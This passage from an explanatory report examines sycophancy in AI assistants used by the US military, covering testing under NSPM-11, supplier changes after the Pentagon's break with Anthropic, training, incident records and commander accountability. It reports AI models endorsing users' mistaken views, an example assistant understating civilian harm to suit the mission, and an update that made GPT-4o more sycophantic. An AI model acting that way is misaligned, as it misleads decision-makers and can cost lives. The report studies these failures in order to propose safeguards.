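American testers may soon be able to include such a test in a standard assessment. NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, a period that ended in early October, though officials must review the methods before any publication. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point to a Pentagon team that Congress has told to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. In their memo, they describe sycophancy as a failure to prepare for, and give the example of an assistant that understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

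Repeat testing may not always happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and aren't rules. The survey gives only a rough picture because it covered few projects and some were at an early stage.

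### What operators lose when the model changes

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how quickly a headquarters can lose a model its staff know. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A memo dated the next day gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exceptions.

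Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Anthropic later lost a legal challenge to the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Suppose an officer has learned from experience that her old assistant defers to her about a quarter of the time. When she is 60% sure and it agrees, she rightly becomes 76% sure. Its replacement defers three-quarters of the time, so the same agreement should raise her confidence only to 64%. Until she learns this, she will be overconfident whenever the new model agrees. If the replacement defers less than the old one, she will make the opposite mistake and undervalue good support. (These rates are invented, and no public test compares the Pentagon's old and new models on this point.)

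Michael publicly compared the models on how much users liked them and how fast they were. Neither measure shows how much a model adjusts its answers to please users, and people in experiments have often liked agreeable models at least as much as more independent ones.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers protects the department if one withdraws or falls behind, and it lets officers compare answers. But it also gives officers less experience with each assistant. An officer who needs 11 months to collect ten known mistakes from one assistant, as in the earlier example, would need 44 months to collect ten from each of four if she divided her questions equally among them.

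She will at least notice a change of supplier. She could more easily miss an update under the same name, and an update can make a model markedly more sycophantic, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did before the company withdrew it. NSPM-11 would help, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could refuse approval until the new version passed the sycophancy test. But the memorandum also orders faster adoption of the newest models, so officials will be under pressure to keep the testing short.

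### Training, and whether warnings help

Much of the available training teaches people to use AI. A photograph accompanying Vincent's report shows a Pentagon team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. NSPM-11 ordered a wider curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current systems. The West Point experiment did not test any lessons, and there is no public account of a course on sycophancy at the academy.

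Heng, who studies the use of AI in decisions to go to war, recommends combining AI education with people whose job is to challenge assumptions and with institutions that keep audit trails. With education alone, an officer has to catch her own mistakes.

No known published trial shows that warning people about sycophancy helps them detect it. The closest evidence is from the simulations of perfectly rational users, in which a warning reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. Real users might respond to a warning by doubting every answer, which would slow them down without helping them choose what to check. A trial could randomly assign officers to receive a warning, practice or neither, then compare which group questioned more of the model's false agreements without also questioning more of its sound ones.

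Practice seems more promising than a warning because it can show officers outcomes they don't get to see in war. An instructor could give an officer 40 files, have her state a view to an assistant that sometimes endorses her mistakes, and then show her which of its answers were false. She might learn to ask a neutral question before stating her view, which helps even if she gets no better at spotting sycophancy. This is an inference from the earlier experiments, and someone should test it before an army builds a course around it.

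CSET proposes examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of units that use decision-support software. A pilot qualified on one type of airliner needs further training before flying another, and an armed force could likewise tie an operator's qualification to a particular AI model.

Giving all 100,000 Maven users two hours of retraining would take 200,000 hours for each new model, or about a year's work for 100 people. Retraining only those who nominate or approve targets would take far less time, but it would leave out intelligence analysts like the one whose chatbot-assisted report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

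### Incident records and responsible-AI officers

CSET also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer, modeled on the safety officers who already handle accidents. This officer would teach colleagues about AI, record system flaws and user mistakes, and report them to a higher authority. Other units could then learn about a problem before they encountered it themselves.

False agreement will rarely appear in such a record unless someone looks for it. If a patrol runs into a battalion that an officer thought had left, the obvious entry is "faulty assessment". The officer may not mention the model, because she remembers it only as confirming what she already knew. The form should therefore include questions about whether anyone consulted a model and what that person believed beforehand.

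A useful record would contain the full prompt, the attached reports, the answer, the model's exact version and, later, the outcome. An investigator could then ask the model the same question without the officer's view. This is the best way to find out whether the model misled anyone, but it may be impossible after a change of supplier unless the department keeps a working copy of the model.

The Pentagon already requires some of this for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. No equivalent rules are known for intelligence assessments that a language model helped to write, although an error in one could kill people just as easily.

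Staffing may limit what the department can do. By February, the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it authorised in the division that helps manage responsible-AI education, KJZZ reports. The GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Officers within units could take on some of the work, but they would need somewhere to send their reports and someone with time to read them.

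Suppliers can't easily fill the gap. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and couldn't see how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that its tools had helped plan the January raid into Venezuela.

### Real control or only blame?

American policy makes commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. According to the summary that precedes Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 places this accountability in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

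The argument for holding a particular commander accountable for a strike is that it gives the commander a reason to demand better evidence. Commanders also have powers that outside inspectors lack, such as delaying an attack or assigning more reviewers. If nobody in particular is accountable, each person in the chain can assume that someone else checked.

Critics reply that someone who signs off on a decision can be blamed for it without having had control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system's failures much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Palantir's technology chief thought human error was the likely cause of the Minab strike. That may be right, but a planner who saw only an outdated record had little chance to correct it.

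How far someone should be held accountable for a check depends largely on whether they can change its conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. In the earlier example, 45-minute checks on 1,000 recommendations a day required 32 reviewers on duty at all times. Repeating the check at three stages would require 94. A captain can't find that many reviewers, and if he has to approve everything anyway, he is responsible for recommendations he couldn't properly check. A general can add staff or accept fewer recommendations, so it makes more sense to hold the general responsible for the workload.

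False agreement also complicates the argument about blame. The law of armed conflict generally judges a commander on the information reasonably available when he decided. A file in which an officer and an AI reach the same conclusion looks stronger than one with the officer's opinion alone, even if the model merely repeated her view. The commander may then have little control and still escape blame, because he seems to have acted on corroborated intelligence.

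An armed force could measure how much control its reviewers have by planting false recommendations in an exercise. Some should confirm what the reviewer already believes. Airport screeners face a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into their X-ray displays. If reviewers stop 80 out of 100 planted recommendations, their approval is a real safeguard, but if they stop only five, it gives the headquarters a record of who signed and very little protection against false recommendations.
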